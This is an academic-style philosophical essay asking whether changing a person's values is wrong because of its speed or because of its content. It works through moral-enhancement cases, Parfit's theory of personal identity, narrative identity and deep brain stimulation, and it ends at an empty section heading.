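# Changing a Person's Values: Does Speed or Content Make It Wrong?

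## The question and the cases that test it

Moral philosophers disagree about when it is acceptable to change another person's values, or one's own. Parents, teachers, therapists and preachers try to change people's values all the time, and few people object to this in itself. Yet many of them would recoil from a drug or brain implant that changed someone's values overnight. The obvious difference is speed, and the question is whether speed itself matters morally or only tends to accompany something else that does.

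The simplest way to ask the question is with a pair of cases from Fabiano's post on an Oxford ethics blog, *Effort, psychological continuity, human enhancement and superintelligence*. A man despises people of other races. In one case he takes a pill before bed and wakes up without the contempt. In the other he loses it over ten years, by working beside people he used to look down on and thinking hard about how he had treated them. He ends up with the same values either way. Fabiano prefers the slow route because more intentions, deliberations and desires connect the man at the start to the man at the end.

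Pills like this became a serious topic in 2008, when the *Journal of Applied Philosophy* published two papers on moral enhancement, meaning an intervention, often biomedical, that is supposed to give someone morally better motives or conduct. Douglas (2008), in *Moral Enhancement*, argued that a person could permissibly take a drug to weaken, say, his aversion to a racial group. In the other paper, Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu feared that technology was letting a corrupt minority inflict disaster on everyone else, and wanted any safe enhancement to be compulsory. They thought biomedical means might improve people more thoroughly and more quickly than education does, so speed entered the debate as a point in favor of enhancement. John Harris objected that people need the freedom to do wrong, and that adjusting emotions without improving moral reasoning is not moral enhancement. David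 DeGrazia warned against exaggerating the value of that freedom. Robert Sparrow saw a difference in kind between a teacher, who treats the pupil as a moral equal, and someone who reshapes another person biologically, as one would work on an object. Specker, Focquaert and colleagues (2014) reviewed 85 articles in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*. They found plenty of argument over whether the means of improvement matter but surprisingly little on changes of identity, and thought that many authors badly overestimated what medicine could do.

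### Content, size and rate

A value is something a person cares about for its own sake and uses to judge her options. A passing desire for a cigarette is not a value, and neither is a belief about the boiling point of water. The racist's contempt involves a value because he ranks people by race when he decides whom to hire, help or believe. The drug in Douglas's example only weakens an emotion, which Douglas calls "counter-moral" because it is either a bad motive itself or interferes with good ones, such as sympathy and fair reasoning. The pill in the matched pair must go further and change what the man cares about.

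The content of a change is which values go and which ones replace them. Its size is how many values change and how central they are to the person. Its rate is the size divided by the time:

rate of change = size of change ÷ time taken

Size has no unit, so the formula is most useful for comparing two changes with the same content and therefore the same size. Ten years is about 3,650 nights, so the pill works at roughly 3,650 times the rate of the reflection. Changes of different sizes are harder to compare. If one woman gives up her religion in a year and another loses her devotion to a football club in an afternoon, which of them changed faster depends on how much more the religion mattered to the first than the club did to the second, and we have no scale for measuring that. The overnight changes in philosophers' examples are also nearly always big, so someone who recoils from one may be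 reacting to how much of the person has changed rather than to its speed. "Gradual reform" means a value change spread over many small steps and a long time, and "abrupt rewriting" means a large one made in a single step or a very short time.

Who makes the change, whether the person consents, and how it happens are also separate questions. Douglas tells a story that helps distinguish them, though his own point is that good motives can grow out of bad ones. A neo-Nazi goes to an anti-Semitic rally. Unexpectedly, his fellow protesters sicken him and the conduct of the horrified Jewish onlookers impresses him, and he leaves with much less aversion to Jewish people. The change is quick, but it involves no drug, nobody set out to produce it, and he never agreed to it.

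### The six cases

Six cases cover most of the ground. Three are fast and three are slow.

1. The pill. A racist man freely takes a pill at night, and by morning his racism has gone.
2. The ten years of reflection. The same man loses the same racism over ten years, through reflection and experience.
3. Cruelty implanted overnight. Somebody fits a device in a kind woman's brain while she sleeps, without asking her. She wakes up enjoying other people's pain.
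4. Cruelty taught through years of schooling. A school praises a kind girl for tormenting weaker pupils and shames her whenever she shows pity. By eighteen she enjoys other people's pain as much as the woman with the implant does.
5. The sudden change of heart. The racist man goes to a public debate and hears an argument against his outlook that he cannot answer. He walks home without the outlook, contempt included.
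6. The years of therapy. A young man grows up among people who teach him to hate his own attraction to men. He asks a therapist to rid him of it, and the two of them work at it for years.

Most people will probably accept cases 2 and 5, condemn cases 3 and 4, feel uneasy about case 6 and argue about case 1. These judgments correspond only loosely to how fast the values change, but speed may still matter, because the six cases differ in so many other ways.

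### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

The fast changes of value that people fear, such as brainwashing or a drug slipped into someone's drink, differ from reflection in more than speed. Somebody else imposes them, usually in secret. They are also passive, meaning that they produce the change by themselves, whereas an active intervention works only through the person's own effort. Reflection is slow, but it is also chosen, open and active. Someone who compares a secret drugging with ten years of reflection and dislikes the drugging has therefore learned almost nothing about whether speed matters. The scholarly literature also groups speed with other features. Specker and colleagues suggest that "unforeseen, instantaneous, uncontrollable and/or drastic" changes in someone's moral dispositions are more likely to disrupt her sense of who she is. That may well be true, but of the four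 adjectives, only "instantaneous" is about speed.

Douglas removes many of the complications from the pill case. He imagines an agent called Smith and makes five assumptions. The intervention can be expected to leave Smith with better motives than he would otherwise have; without it, some of his motives would be bad, not just mediocre; it works by weakening an emotion; it has no other effects except those that follow from the change in his motives; and Smith chooses it freely and for the best possible reasons. These assumptions rule out coercion and side effects. Douglas then compares Smith with Jones, who is in the same position except that she can improve her motives by self-education. Jones clearly has some reason to do so. Douglas asks what that reason is, and the natural answers (good consequences, concern for others) apply to Smith as well.

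This is a comparison of means, however, and Douglas does not say how long Jones takes. Anyone who wants to borrow Smith and Jones for a test of speed has to notice that the pill is both quicker than self-education and more passive, so any remaining unease could come from either difference. Two variations help. Let the man take the same drug in tiny doses over ten years, so that his racism fades as slowly as it would through reflection. Comparing that with case 1 changes the speed and leaves the means alone. Or compare case 2 with case 5, where the man's own thinking does much of the work both times and one change takes ten years and the other an evening. (Even that pair isn't perfect. The ten years contain a good deal of experience that the evening does not.)

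The two cases must also give the person the same options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a well-known matched pair from James Rachels. One man drowns his young cousin in the bath. Another goes in to drown his cousin, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and lets him die. Rachels thinks the two behave equally badly, and concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Scott Hill replies that the cases are not properly matched, because the man who finds the boy drowning could either kill him or let him die, while the other man never had the option of merely letting him die. The racist's case can have the same flaw. A man who takes the pill because reflection has failed him is choosing between the pill and staying a racist, which is the choice Douglas gives Smith. A man who could have spent the ten years reflecting, but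 would rather not, is choosing between two ways to stop being a racist. Critics who find the pill "too easy" tend to have in mind the man who could have reflected.

### Three claims about speed

Even with everything else held fixed, "speed matters" can mean three different things.

It can mean that speed in itself counts against an act, though perhaps only slightly. On this view, taking the pill may still be the right choice for the racist overall, but its suddenness counts against it, just as suddenness counts against the change of heart in case 5.

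The objection to speed can instead mean that speed is a sign that something else about the change is probably wrong. Cash in an unmarked envelope is a sign of bribery, though there is nothing wrong with paying in cash. Sudden changes of value might arouse suspicion in the same way, because so many of them are imposed or secret. If speed is only a sign, the objection should disappear once it is certain that nobody has imposed or hidden anything, though speed would still be worth watching for in practice.

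Or it can mean that speed matters only in combination with other features. Perhaps suddenness makes an imposed change worse, because the victim has no time to resist, but does no harm when the person has chosen the change. This claim is easy to confuse with the view that speed is only a sign, but here speed itself causes some of the damage when the other features are present.

### Why one matched pair cannot settle it

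Suppose someone compares the pill with the ten years of reflection, corrects for everything above, and finds no moral difference. That would not show that speed never matters, for a reason Kagan (1988) gives in *The additive fallacy*. Kagan criticizes all "contrast arguments", including Rachels's argument about the bath. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Kagan thinks such arguments depend on the assumption that a morally relevant factor must make a difference in every pair of cases where only that factor varies. That assumption rests on another, that the moral status of an act is a sum to which each factor contributes a separate amount. But the factors might multiply, or combine in some other way. Kagan also points out that someone could produce another pair, as well matched as Rachels's, in which the killing seems far worse than the letting die. If one pair were enough to prove a general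 claim, the two pairs together would prove a contradiction.

Some made-up numbers show how this applies to speed. Let a higher number mean a worse act.

| | Slow, chosen | Fast, chosen | Slow, imposed | Fast, imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed always adds 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Speed adds 3, but only to imposed changes | 0 | 0 | 5 | 8 |

If the bottom row is correct, a philosopher who looks only at chosen changes will find no difference between fast and slow and conclude that speed is harmless. A philosopher who looks only at imposed changes will find a difference of 3 and may well conclude that speed is bad in itself. Both will be wrong, even though they matched their cases properly. To tell the rows apart, we need at least two pairs of cases, one with the factor suspected of interacting with speed and one without it.

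Cases 1 to 4 nearly supply the two pairs, but content and consent both change between the pairs. Cases 1 and 2 remove a bad value by the man's own choice, while cases 3 and 4 put in a bad value that somebody else has chosen. Separating content from consent requires extra versions, such as one in which a doctor cures a racist overnight without asking him, and another in which the doctor does it by stealth over ten years.

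Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, gives an example, inspired by Kant and taken from Graham Oddie, of a factor that can make things better or worse depending on what accompanies it. On Kant's view, happiness makes things better when the happy person is virtuous and worse when she is vicious. Simple addition rules this out, because if the value of "virtuous and happy" is just the value of "virtuous" plus the value of "happy", happiness must make the same difference to everybody.

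Brown does not think that addition itself is at fault, though. The simple rule is absurd on its own terms. Apply it to a proposition X joined to itself: "X and X" is just X, so the value of X must equal twice the value of X, and everything is worth zero. The rule counts overlapping parts twice. Brown's repaired version is

v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(not-X or Y)

where v is value and the last term covers the part of "X and Y" that does not overlap with X. With virtue as X and happiness as Y, the last term is the value of "not virtuous or happy", and nothing forces happiness to make the same difference to the vicious. Kant's view survives. Brown suggests renaming Kagan's mistake the "Naive Additive Fallacy". The correction seems right, and it leaves the warning about single pairs standing. The bottom row of the table is a sum as well, once "fast and imposed" has an entry of its own. What nobody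 may assume is that speed contributes the same amount wherever it turns up.

In the debate about killing, Warren Quinn distinguished how hard an act is to justify from how bad it is when nothing justifies it. The police need less of a reason to enter someone's home than an ordinary citizen does, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. The distinction matters for the two cruelty cases, 3 and 4, because nothing justifies making a kind person cruel, at any speed. Finding them equally monstrous therefore doesn't settle whether a fast change needs a stronger justification than a slow one when there is a good reason to make the change.

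## Speed and remaining the same person

If speed matters in itself, an abrupt change must destroy something that a gradual one leaves intact. The most direct suggestion is that it destroys the person, which would make it bad for much the same reason that death is. On this view, a racist man who reforms over ten years survives to enjoy his better character, but if a pill reforms him overnight, he is partly gone and somebody with his face and memories takes his place.

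The argument needs an account of what makes someone the same person over time, and much of this debate uses the one given by the British philosopher Derek Parfit in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit starts from direct psychological links. For example, a woman remembers a swim she had yesterday, carries out an intention she formed last week, and still loves the brother she loved as a child. A person is psychologically connected across two times when links like these hold between them. Connectedness comes in degrees, because there may be several thousand links or only one. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. A man of sixty may remember nothing of being six and want nothing that the boy wanted. But he was strongly connected from each day to the next for nearly 20,000 days, so he is continuous with the boy even though he is hardly connected to him.

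### Why an overnight change might resemble death

João Fabiano uses these ideas to defend gradual change in his post on Practical Ethics, the Oxford blog. He agrees with Douglas that effort has no value for its own sake, so a woman who picks a harder route to exactly the same result is wasting her time. He values continuity instead. Suppose someone kills a man and puts a slightly better man in his place. Some people would still see a loss. Likewise, 365 people who each live for one day do not seem equivalent to one person who lives for a year. How good things are at one time can therefore depend on who existed earlier.

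Fabiano then compares a severe stroke with a long and eventful life. Either may leave a person with few links to her earlier self, but the stroke is closer to sudden death, while the long life is only longevity. He puts near-instant enhancement towards the stroke end, and concludes that it is intrinsically worse than slow self-improvement with the same result. (He has the same worry about superintelligent AI, which might improve the world so abruptly that continuity suffered even if its goals were good.)

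Fabiano's doctoral thesis, *Probing the risks of moral enhancement* (2018), makes the argument more carefully and for a more extreme case, in which people enhance themselves so radically that they acquire a higher moral status than ordinary humans. If John does this and Jim does not, Jim's standing falls relative to John's. Douglas had suggested that John's gain balances Jim's loss. Fabiano replies that Jim suffers his whole loss, whereas the being who enjoys John's gain is only loosely connected to John. If the gain and the loss are each worth 10, and the new John keeps 60 percent of the old John's links, the change is worth only 6 to John, so it partly defeats his purpose. Similarly, Fabiano says the pill is arguably better for the racist than staying a racist but, other things being equal, worse than gradual moral education.

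Fabiano concedes, though, that Douglas is probably right if the enhancement proceeds gradually, by moderate steps, and he drops the objection in that case. In a footnote, he suggests that careful, gradual enhancement might even leave someone with more links to her past than she would otherwise have had, because she would have a richer mind and would have intended the changes. His argument is therefore about speed, since two people could end up with identical characters, one quickly and one gradually, and he would object only to the quick change.

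Fabiano allows that even radical enhancement would probably preserve the flow of consciousness and the memory of past experiences. It would damage such things as a person's desires about what to desire and her willingness to cooperate. The pill that removes the racist's contempt overnight destroys far less. He wakes up still in love with his wife and still meaning to fix the gutter. He also took the pill because he intended to lose his contempt, and the link between an intention and the act that fulfils it is one of the links that make up connectedness.

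Fabiano's main evidence in the racist's case is that the reflective route contains many closely connected stages and the pill route only a handful. But ten years contain more stages than one night regardless of what happens in them, and the man who takes the pill will normally live through the next ten years too. Both men lose the same racism over those ten years. The man who takes the pill has one night with an unusually large loss and 3,649 ordinary nights, while the man who reflects has 3,650 nights, each with a very slightly larger loss than an ordinary night.

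So the pill is worse only if one big loss is worse than many small losses that add up to it. That would be true if, for example, badness grew with the square of the loss. Losing 100 links in one night would then score 100² = 10,000, while losing 10 links on each of ten nights would score 10 × 10² = 1,000. If badness grew in proportion to the loss, both changes would score the same. Fabiano therefore needs a reason to believe that badness grows with something like the square of the loss.

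### What Lewis and McMahan can contribute

Fabiano looks for a reason partly in the work of the American philosopher David Lewis. As Fabiano reads him, Lewis thought that an abrupt drop in connectedness, such as a stroke might cause, was a greater loss than a slow decline over the 900 years of Methuselah's life. Gilmore's *Homunculi are people too!* quotes Lewis's definition of a person as "a maximal R-interrelated aggregate of person-stages". A person-stage is a person during some short stretch of time, and R is the relation of psychological continuity and connectedness. "Interrelated" means that every stage bears R to every other, including the first to the last. "Maximal" means that adding any other stage would break this.

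The requirement about the first and last stages is awkward for anyone who wants to defend gradual change. *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001) describes a consequence of Lewis's theory that Lewis accepted: if a human body, such as Methuselah's, lived longer than its connectedness lasted, it would later house a different person. Methuselah would lose his connectedness over centuries, while someone who had a sufficiently severe stroke could lose it in an afternoon, but neither person would survive. The excellent reason to prefer Methuselah's fate is that he lives longer. Applied to the pill, this suggests that the racist's loss from changing overnight is the ten years he would have lived while gradually becoming less racist.

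The other idea comes from Jeff McMahan, who thinks that a person's present interest in some future depends on how good that future would be for her and how closely she would be related, psychologically, to the person enjoying it. He calls this her time-relative interest. Fabiano's discount on John's gain comes from this idea. McMahan applies it to radical enhancement. Someone who became vastly more intelligent, with emotions she cannot now imagine, might be as remote from her present self as a dog that turned into a person would be from the dog it had been. She might therefore have little selfish reason to want the change.

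The example is powerful, but the dog is equally far from the person whether the transformation takes a night or a decade. Time-relative interests can favor the faster route. Suppose that ten years of ordinary life would leave the racist with a third of his present links, and that the pill would remove a tenth of them at once. The pill would benefit him tomorrow, when he would still have 90 percent of today's links. Most of the benefit of slow reform would arrive years from now, when he would have little more than a third. If we discount each benefit by the links that remain when it arrives, he has more reason to want the pill. McMahan's idea counts against large changes and distant benefits. It counts against an abrupt change only when the change is large, and it counts just as much against a gradual change of the same size by the time that change is complete.

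### Parfit's threshold as a daily speed limit

Parfit's own theory does contain something that looks like a rule about speed. Being the same person is a transitive relation: if the boy is the same person as the young man, and the young man is the same person as the pensioner, then the boy is the same person as the pensioner. Strong connectedness isn't transitive, since each day can be strongly connected to the next while the first is barely connected to the last. So Parfit considers defining personal identity by a chain of strongly connected days, which requires him to say how much connectedness is enough. His answer is that the number of connections over a day must be "at least half the number" that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly all actual people. He doesn't claim the figure is exact, and he thinks no exact figure would be plausible for a matter of degree.

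Suppose, for example, that a person has 1,000 links, nearly all of which survive an ordinary day. The threshold is then about 500, and the chain breaks if the person loses more than that in a day. Now suppose that a scientist replaces 40 percent of the person's current links on each of five days, choosing old and new ones alike. We can ignore the few links that an ordinary day would remove.

| Day | Links surviving from the day before | Original links left |
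|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 600 |
| 2 | 600 | 360 |
| 3 | 600 | 216 |
| 4 | 600 | 130 |
| 5 | 600 | 78 |

Six hundred links survive each day, so the person passes every time, and psychological continuity holds throughout. Yet after five days only about 78 of the original links remain (1,000 × 0.6⁵). A second scientist replaces 60 percent of another person's links in one night and then stops. That person fails because only 400 links survive, although that is about five times as many as the first person kept. If the second scientist had replaced 300 links one night and the other 300 later in the week, psychological continuity would have held, and the same 400 links would have been left.

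The threshold therefore limits how fast a person may change, but not how much they may change in total. The choice of a day as the unit is also arbitrary. If Parfit had required half the usual links to survive over a week instead, the first scientist would have broken the rule as well.

Parfit thinks connectedness is more important than continuity, "both in theory and in practice". By that measure, the person with 400 links has kept more of what matters than the person with 78, despite failing the test. This is a problem for the reply that the test's limit, though arbitrary in its details, still protects something important. An ordinary person of seventy may have fewer than 78 links left from her teens, and nobody treats that as a disaster. But she has had decades in which to finish things, forget them and move on, while the person whom the first scientist treated has had five days. Those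 decades may be what makes aging tolerable. If so, slowing an intervention down enough to pass Parfit's test would do little good.

Parfit also describes a narrower version of the theory, in which it matters what caused the links to change. Someone's character can change radically without a break if she brings the change about deliberately, or if it comes from growing older or is a natural response to experience. There is a break if the change is radical, unwanted and caused by abnormal interference, such as "direct tampering with the brain". This version fits many people's reactions to the six cases fairly well, and speed isn't one of its conditions. Ten years of unwanted daily tampering would seem to count as a break, while a natural change of heart in one evening would not. However, Parfit prefers versions of the theory that allow the links to have any reliable cause, or any cause at all.

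### Giving values more weight

So far every link has counted equally, which may seem absurd. Suppose that values make up 100 of a kind woman's 1,000 links. A surgeon could replace all her values overnight and leave 900 links in place. By Parfit's test she would be continuous with the woman who went to sleep, and she would pass as easily as someone who had forgotten 100 details of a holiday. If people fear abrupt rewriting because they fear ceasing to exist, a test she passes so easily does not capture what they fear.

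The obvious repair is to count values for more. Parfit gives some encouragement here. A note of his excludes links that do not distinguish one person from another, such as remembering how to walk. If half of the 1,000 links are of that kind, values become 100 out of 500, but the woman still keeps 80 percent. He also remarks that he would rather suffer amnesia than have surgery that gave him a quite different and "obnoxious" character, which suggests that character matters more to him than memory does. (The word "obnoxious" makes this hard to interpret. He might feel differently about surgery that made him kinder.)

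The arithmetic of the repair is simple. Let each value count w times as much as any other link. The total is then 900 + 100w, and replacing all the values leaves 900. The woman fails the test when

900 < ½(900 + 100w), which means w > 9.

So a complete overnight change of values breaks continuity only if each value counts for more than nine ordinary links. That weighting isn't outrageous, and someone who cares more about his conscience than about his memories might accept it.

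It makes much less difference to the pill case. If the racist's contempt is 5 of his 100 values, losing it removes 5w out of 900 + 100w, which is less than 5 percent however large w is. The pill could break the chain only if his racism outweighed everything else about him combined. Some men may be like that, but the philosophers' example is about an ordinary racist.

Giving values extra weight doesn't protect anyone from slow change either. Let w be 20, so the woman's links total 2,900. A surgeon who replaces all 100 values at once leaves 900, or 31 percent, and breaks the chain. If the surgeon replaces 50 values this month and the other 50 next month, 1,900 of the 2,900 survive each operation, or 66 percent, and the chain holds. In both cases the woman loses every value she had. The more heavily we weight values, the more serious that loss looks, and the odder it seems that splitting the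 change into two operations should make it acceptable.

People who care intensely about their values can see even a slow loss of them as the end of the person. Parfit's *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, whatever he says later. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, she should think that he has ceased to exist and regard her husband as a later self. Years later he does ask for her consent, and she may well feel that giving it would betray the young man she married.

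His ideals have faded at the usual pace, without any drug. The same essay quotes a passage from Solzhenitsyn about Nadya, who has waited fourteen years for her husband and dreads that the man who comes home will be a stranger with his name. Parfit also suggests that a convict may deserve less punishment for a crime he committed long ago, because he is now only weakly connected to his earlier self. In all of these examples, the connections weaken because a long time has passed.

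However, the Russian wants to keep his ideals, and a person who loses a trait she treasures may lose more than one who loses a trait she despises, even if each loss is a single link. A man who longs to be free of his racism might reasonably feel that the pill makes him more himself. If so, how bad it is to lose a link depends on what the link is and what the person thinks of it, and the rate of loss again plays no part in the explanation.

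### Whether moral enhancement can kill

In *Moral Enhancement Can Kill* (2018), Parker Crutchfield makes the boldest claim about values and identity. Crutchfield relies on five 2014 studies by the psychologist Nina Strohminger and the philosopher Shaun Nichols of what ordinary people think makes someone the same person. Respondents considered a patient who loses a mental faculty after a brain transplant, a pill that alters mental features, a soul that moves to a new body, and reincarnation. In the last study, they imagined meeting an old friend who had changed over time. Each time, they tied identity more closely to moral traits, such as honesty, compassion or racism, than to memory or anything else in the mind.

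Crutchfield imagines a woman with exactly 100 moral traits and an intervention that, without her consent, replaces them all at once with 100 different ones. If moral traits are essential to identity, the original woman no longer exists, and Crutchfield argues that she has therefore died. The alternative is that she and her successor are both alive in the same body, which seems worse. So the intervention has killed her, and if someone administered it intentionally and without justification, the killing is murder.

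Crutchfield concedes that this implies more deaths than we ordinarily recognize. A selfish man might become generous after a stranger saves his life, and if enough of his moral traits changed, the stranger would have caused his death by rescuing him. Crutchfield accepts that some readers will find this counterintuitive but does not take it as a refutation, though others may. When a family says that a man is "not the same person" since his accident, they do not usually mean that he has died, and the people in the five studies may have been speaking in the same way. Crutchfield answers that there is no independent reason to think ordinary people are wrong about identity. But even if they are right, they may not have meant that the original person had died.

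Crutchfield assumes that the change is total and immediate because gradual change leads to an old puzzle. If a scientist replaces one trait out of 100, the woman surely survives. If replacing one trait makes no difference the first time, it should make none the hundredth time, yet by then none of her original traits remains. Crutchfield mentions two ways out. There may be a precise point at which she ceases to exist, though nobody can know where it is. Or the answer may depend on who is asking. Colleagues at a homeless charity who know her only for her compassion may correctly say that she is gone once it has disappeared, while her family, who know more of her, may correctly say that she is still there. On either solution, a gradual change can end a person as thoroughly as a sudden one, though it is harder to say when. The fifth study fits this reading, since the old friend had changed over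 time and moral traits still mattered most.

Crutchfield also makes an exception for volunteers. Someone who asks for moral enhancement usually wants to be a better person, and that wish is itself a moral trait, which can survive the intervention and preserve her identity. The racist who freely takes the pill would then remain the same person however quickly it worked. The exception seems right, but it has little to do with volunteering, because many people who would refuse a drug also want to be better, and they too would remain the same people if that wish survived.

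Holmen (2022), in *A Note on Psychological Continuity Theories of Identity and Neurointerventions*, replies by applying the theory to two programs for changing a criminal offender's psychology. He divides the offender's links into four equal groups, q, y, x and z. In a "sweeping" program, the state replaces all four at once, so strong connectedness fails and, on Parfit's theory, the offender ceases to exist. In a "gradual" program, the state replaces one group per session, in that order. Each session leaves three quarters of the links in place, which is more than half, so strong connectedness holds from one session to the next. On Parfit's theory, the offender therefore survives the gradual program, even though it produces exactly the same new psychology as the sweeping one.

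Holmen concludes that anyone worried about killing offenders should keep each session below the threshold, and that the pressing question is then whether such a radical transformation is acceptable at all. He doesn't assume that the slow program is better overall, because a half-changed offender might seriously hurt other prisoners between sessions. His example also raises a problem for Crutchfield. If the sweeping program is as bad as killing, it would be very surprising if spreading it over four appointments removed everything wrong with it. Anyone who still recoils from the gradual program, as I suspect many people would, must be objecting to something other than a break in psychological continuity. Philosophers who think that a person is a living organism will deny that either program kills anyone, because the organism survives both.

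Current technology is far from making either program possible. Holmen mentions drugs that reduce sexual desire or the craving for alcohol, one study in which magnetic stimulation of the brain shifted people's political and religious beliefs, and early research, mostly in animals, on altering memories. None of these comes close to replacing half of a person's links, and he doesn't suggest that such treatments would end a person's existence. He thinks most of the effects that brain interventions actually have on identity concern how people understand their own lives, which is a different subject.

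### Interrupting a life story

The philosopher Marya Schechtman separates the question of whether someone still exists from the question of which values, beliefs, desires and other features make her the person she is. Schechtman calls the second the characterization question. In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), she answers that people make themselves who they are by understanding their lives as stories. The parts of the story have to make sense in light of one another, and the whole has to fit the facts. This account, known as narrative identity, offers another way to argue that speed matters, because a woman might easily pass Parfit's test and still be unable to explain to herself how she came to care about what she now cares about.

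A sudden change of values can disrupt a person's life story if he can't explain it. The racist who wakes up one morning without his contempt may have no idea why, whereas the man who reflects for ten years can describe the colleague he misjudged and the evening when he first felt ashamed. The man who freely takes the pill can also explain his change. He was ashamed of himself, couldn't talk himself out of his contempt, and went to a doctor. His story is shorter and perhaps less impressive, but it isn't hard to follow. He would be left without a story if he didn't know what had changed him, or couldn't connect his new character with anything he wanted before. Slow changes can also have this effect. Some dementias alter a person's character over years, and the patient and her family may be unable to make sense of what is happening.

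Philosophers usually discuss deep brain stimulation here. Surgeons implant electrodes that send a current into selected parts of the brain, most often to relieve the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, and some of the effects begin soon after a doctor switches the current on. Schechtman wrote about it in 2010 from the point of view of narrative. In *Moral Enhancement: Do Means Matter Morally?* (2015), Farah Focquaert and Maartje Schermer say they think passive interventions are more likely than active ones to disrupt identity. An abrupt change that the patient has not worked for is a clear example of this danger.

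They think passive interventions can still be ethical if the right safeguards are in place. Their diagnosis suggests that it would help to tell the patient beforehand that her character might change, let her decide with that in mind, and help her and her family make sense of the change afterwards. None of these requires the change itself to be slower. A patient whose outlook changes in an hour can spend the following year working out what it means to her, much as people do after a bereavement or the birth of a child. If she succeeds, the break in her story was real but temporary, and speed did harm only because her understanding came late. Holmen leaves open whether offenders could fit a radical change into their stories even if it came gradually.

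It is uncertain how often deep brain stimulation changes patients' personalities. In 2018, Frederic Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen reviewed more than 1,535 articles for evidence that it alters personality, identity, autonomy or the sense of self. They found a growing number of theoretical papers that mentioned such changes, but very few first-hand studies that supported them, along with many reports of single cases. They suspected that the ethical debate had become a speculative "bubble". The shortage of studies doesn't show that the changes are rare, and the reviewers still considered them a serious concern for patients and called for better ways to measure them. But a single case report can show only that one patient changed, not what proportion of patients change or whether those who change quickly find it harder to go on with their lives than those who change slowly.

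## Speed and the chance to reflect, object and stop

The next defense of gradual change is about control. A slow change gives a person time to judge what is happening to her and reject the rest of it. A woman who is reading her way out of her religion over five years can put the books away in the second year, but if a surgeon removes her religion while she sleeps, the change is over before she can form an opinion about it. A sudden change can therefore wrong her even if she remains the same person throughout.

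### Stopping halfway

Focquaert and Schermer make this case with the example of a woman who has a bad temper and poor impulse control. She tries cognitive behavioral therapy, in which a patient works with a therapist and consciously applies new ways of thinking in her daily life. After a while she may be glad to find that she stays out of trouble, or she may find that she is losing things she cares about, such as spontaneity and living on the edge. Because the change is still incomplete, she can think about where it is heading. She can then keep up the parts she likes, perhaps counting to ten before she answers her boss, and drop the parts she doesn't, or quit the therapy altogether.

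Focquaert and Schermer regard the freedom to quit as part of autonomy. They draw a comparison with a woman who has advanced cancer. She may reasonably agree to aggressive chemotherapy with a very slim chance of a cure, but her consent doesn't bind her to continue. She may later stop just as reasonably, even though she will die.

An electrode in the brain would change the angry woman's behavior without her having to practice anything, and it could work without her consent. Focquaert and Schermer think she could not deliberate about the results in the same gradual way, or accept some and reject others. They worry especially about parents who might choose such treatments for their children, and about courts that might offer them to offenders in place of another punishment.

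They conclude that how active or passive a treatment is matters morally, but whether it targets the brain or the mind does not in itself. Neurofeedback, in which patients watch a display of their own brain activity and learn to alter it, falls somewhere in the middle between active and passive.

Effort and slowness both protect the woman in therapy. She can stop the therapy by doing nothing, because it needs her effort, and its slowness gives her time to stop before the change is complete. A passive treatment can offer both protections. A man who takes a tablet every morning makes no effort beyond swallowing it, but he can give it up tomorrow. If a doctor puts six months' supply of the same drug under his skin, the treatment is hardly more passive, but it is much harder to leave. The freedom to withdraw depends on how a treatment is divided up and whether anyone can undo it, which only roughly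 matches the distinction between active and passive treatments.

One of Focquaert and Schermer's own examples suggests that slowness can also fail to protect a patient. A 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease became euphoric and uninhibited after receiving deep brain stimulation. He started a relationship with a married woman, spent much of his savings on clothes and parties, and took out mortgages to buy several houses. His condition worsened gradually until he was manic. While the stimulator was on, he denied that his personality had changed. When it was off, his Parkinson's symptoms returned, but he admitted that his judgment had been impaired. He had plenty of time to notice the change, but the stimulation impaired the judgment he needed to use that time, and he regained the ability to object only when it was turned off.

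A drug might also make an active process faster. In *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement*, Gordon, Cheung and colleagues (2024) contrast a woman who works on her character for years with one who takes a pill and instantly gets the same character. They think the pill might make the second woman's achievement less valuable, but that realistic moral enhancers would not work like that. A psychedelic drug, for instance, might help someone reflect on moral reasons, but she would still do the reflecting herself. If the drug helped her see in an afternoon what would otherwise have taken her years, the change would be both fast and active.

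### Levy's parity principle

The philosopher Neil Levy's parity principle, which Focquaert and Schermer quote from his 2007 book *Neuroethics*, requires us to treat internal and external interventions alike unless we can find an ethically relevant difference between them. This only puts the burden of proof on those who claim there is a difference, and Focquaert and Schermer accept that burden and try to meet it. Levy (2016) went further in a *St Cross Seminar* at Oxford, arguing that an intervention's moral status depends on how it affects the person, not on the means used.

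João Fabiano described the talk in *Cognitive Enhancement*, a post for the Uehiro Oxford Institute. Levy asked his audience to imagine two ways of making a man more individualistic. Someone could get him to read the complete works of Ayn Rand, the novelist who celebrated self-interest, or could perform a small operation on the relevant part of his brain while he slept. Levy claimed that the man has the same amount of control either way. He added that works of art can improve people's emotions or morals without their intending it, and that advertising is already a powerful outside influence on people.

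Fabiano objected that people make decisions during a change as well as before it. A man halfway through Rand's novels can decide that individualism is wrong, but he couldn't do so halfway through an operation performed in his sleep. A reader replied beneath the post that this misses the point of the parity principle, which applies only when all else is equal, and that this condition isn't met if the books give the man more time to change his mind.

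The reader's logic is right, because Levy cares about an intervention's effects on the person, and losing any chance to back out is surely one of them. But this reply makes the principle much less useful for defending an actual overnight operation. Most people who recoil from the operation do so because the man cannot argue with it. If "all else equal" requires that he can, the principle permits an operation quite unlike the one in Levy's example.

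Levy also claimed that the distinction between direct and indirect interventions is useless even as a rule of thumb, because indirect ones currently threaten our autonomy "far more often and far more deeply". The point about frequency is a weak argument. People see advertisements every day and hardly ever have brain surgery, so advertising could easily do more damage in total while being much less dangerous each time. Car crashes, similarly, kill more Americans than motorcycle crashes do, even though motorcycles are the more dangerous way to travel. The claim about depth is harder to dismiss. Growing up in a closed religious sect, for example, probably shapes a person's values more thoroughly than any existing drug could.

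### Smith and the freedom to fall

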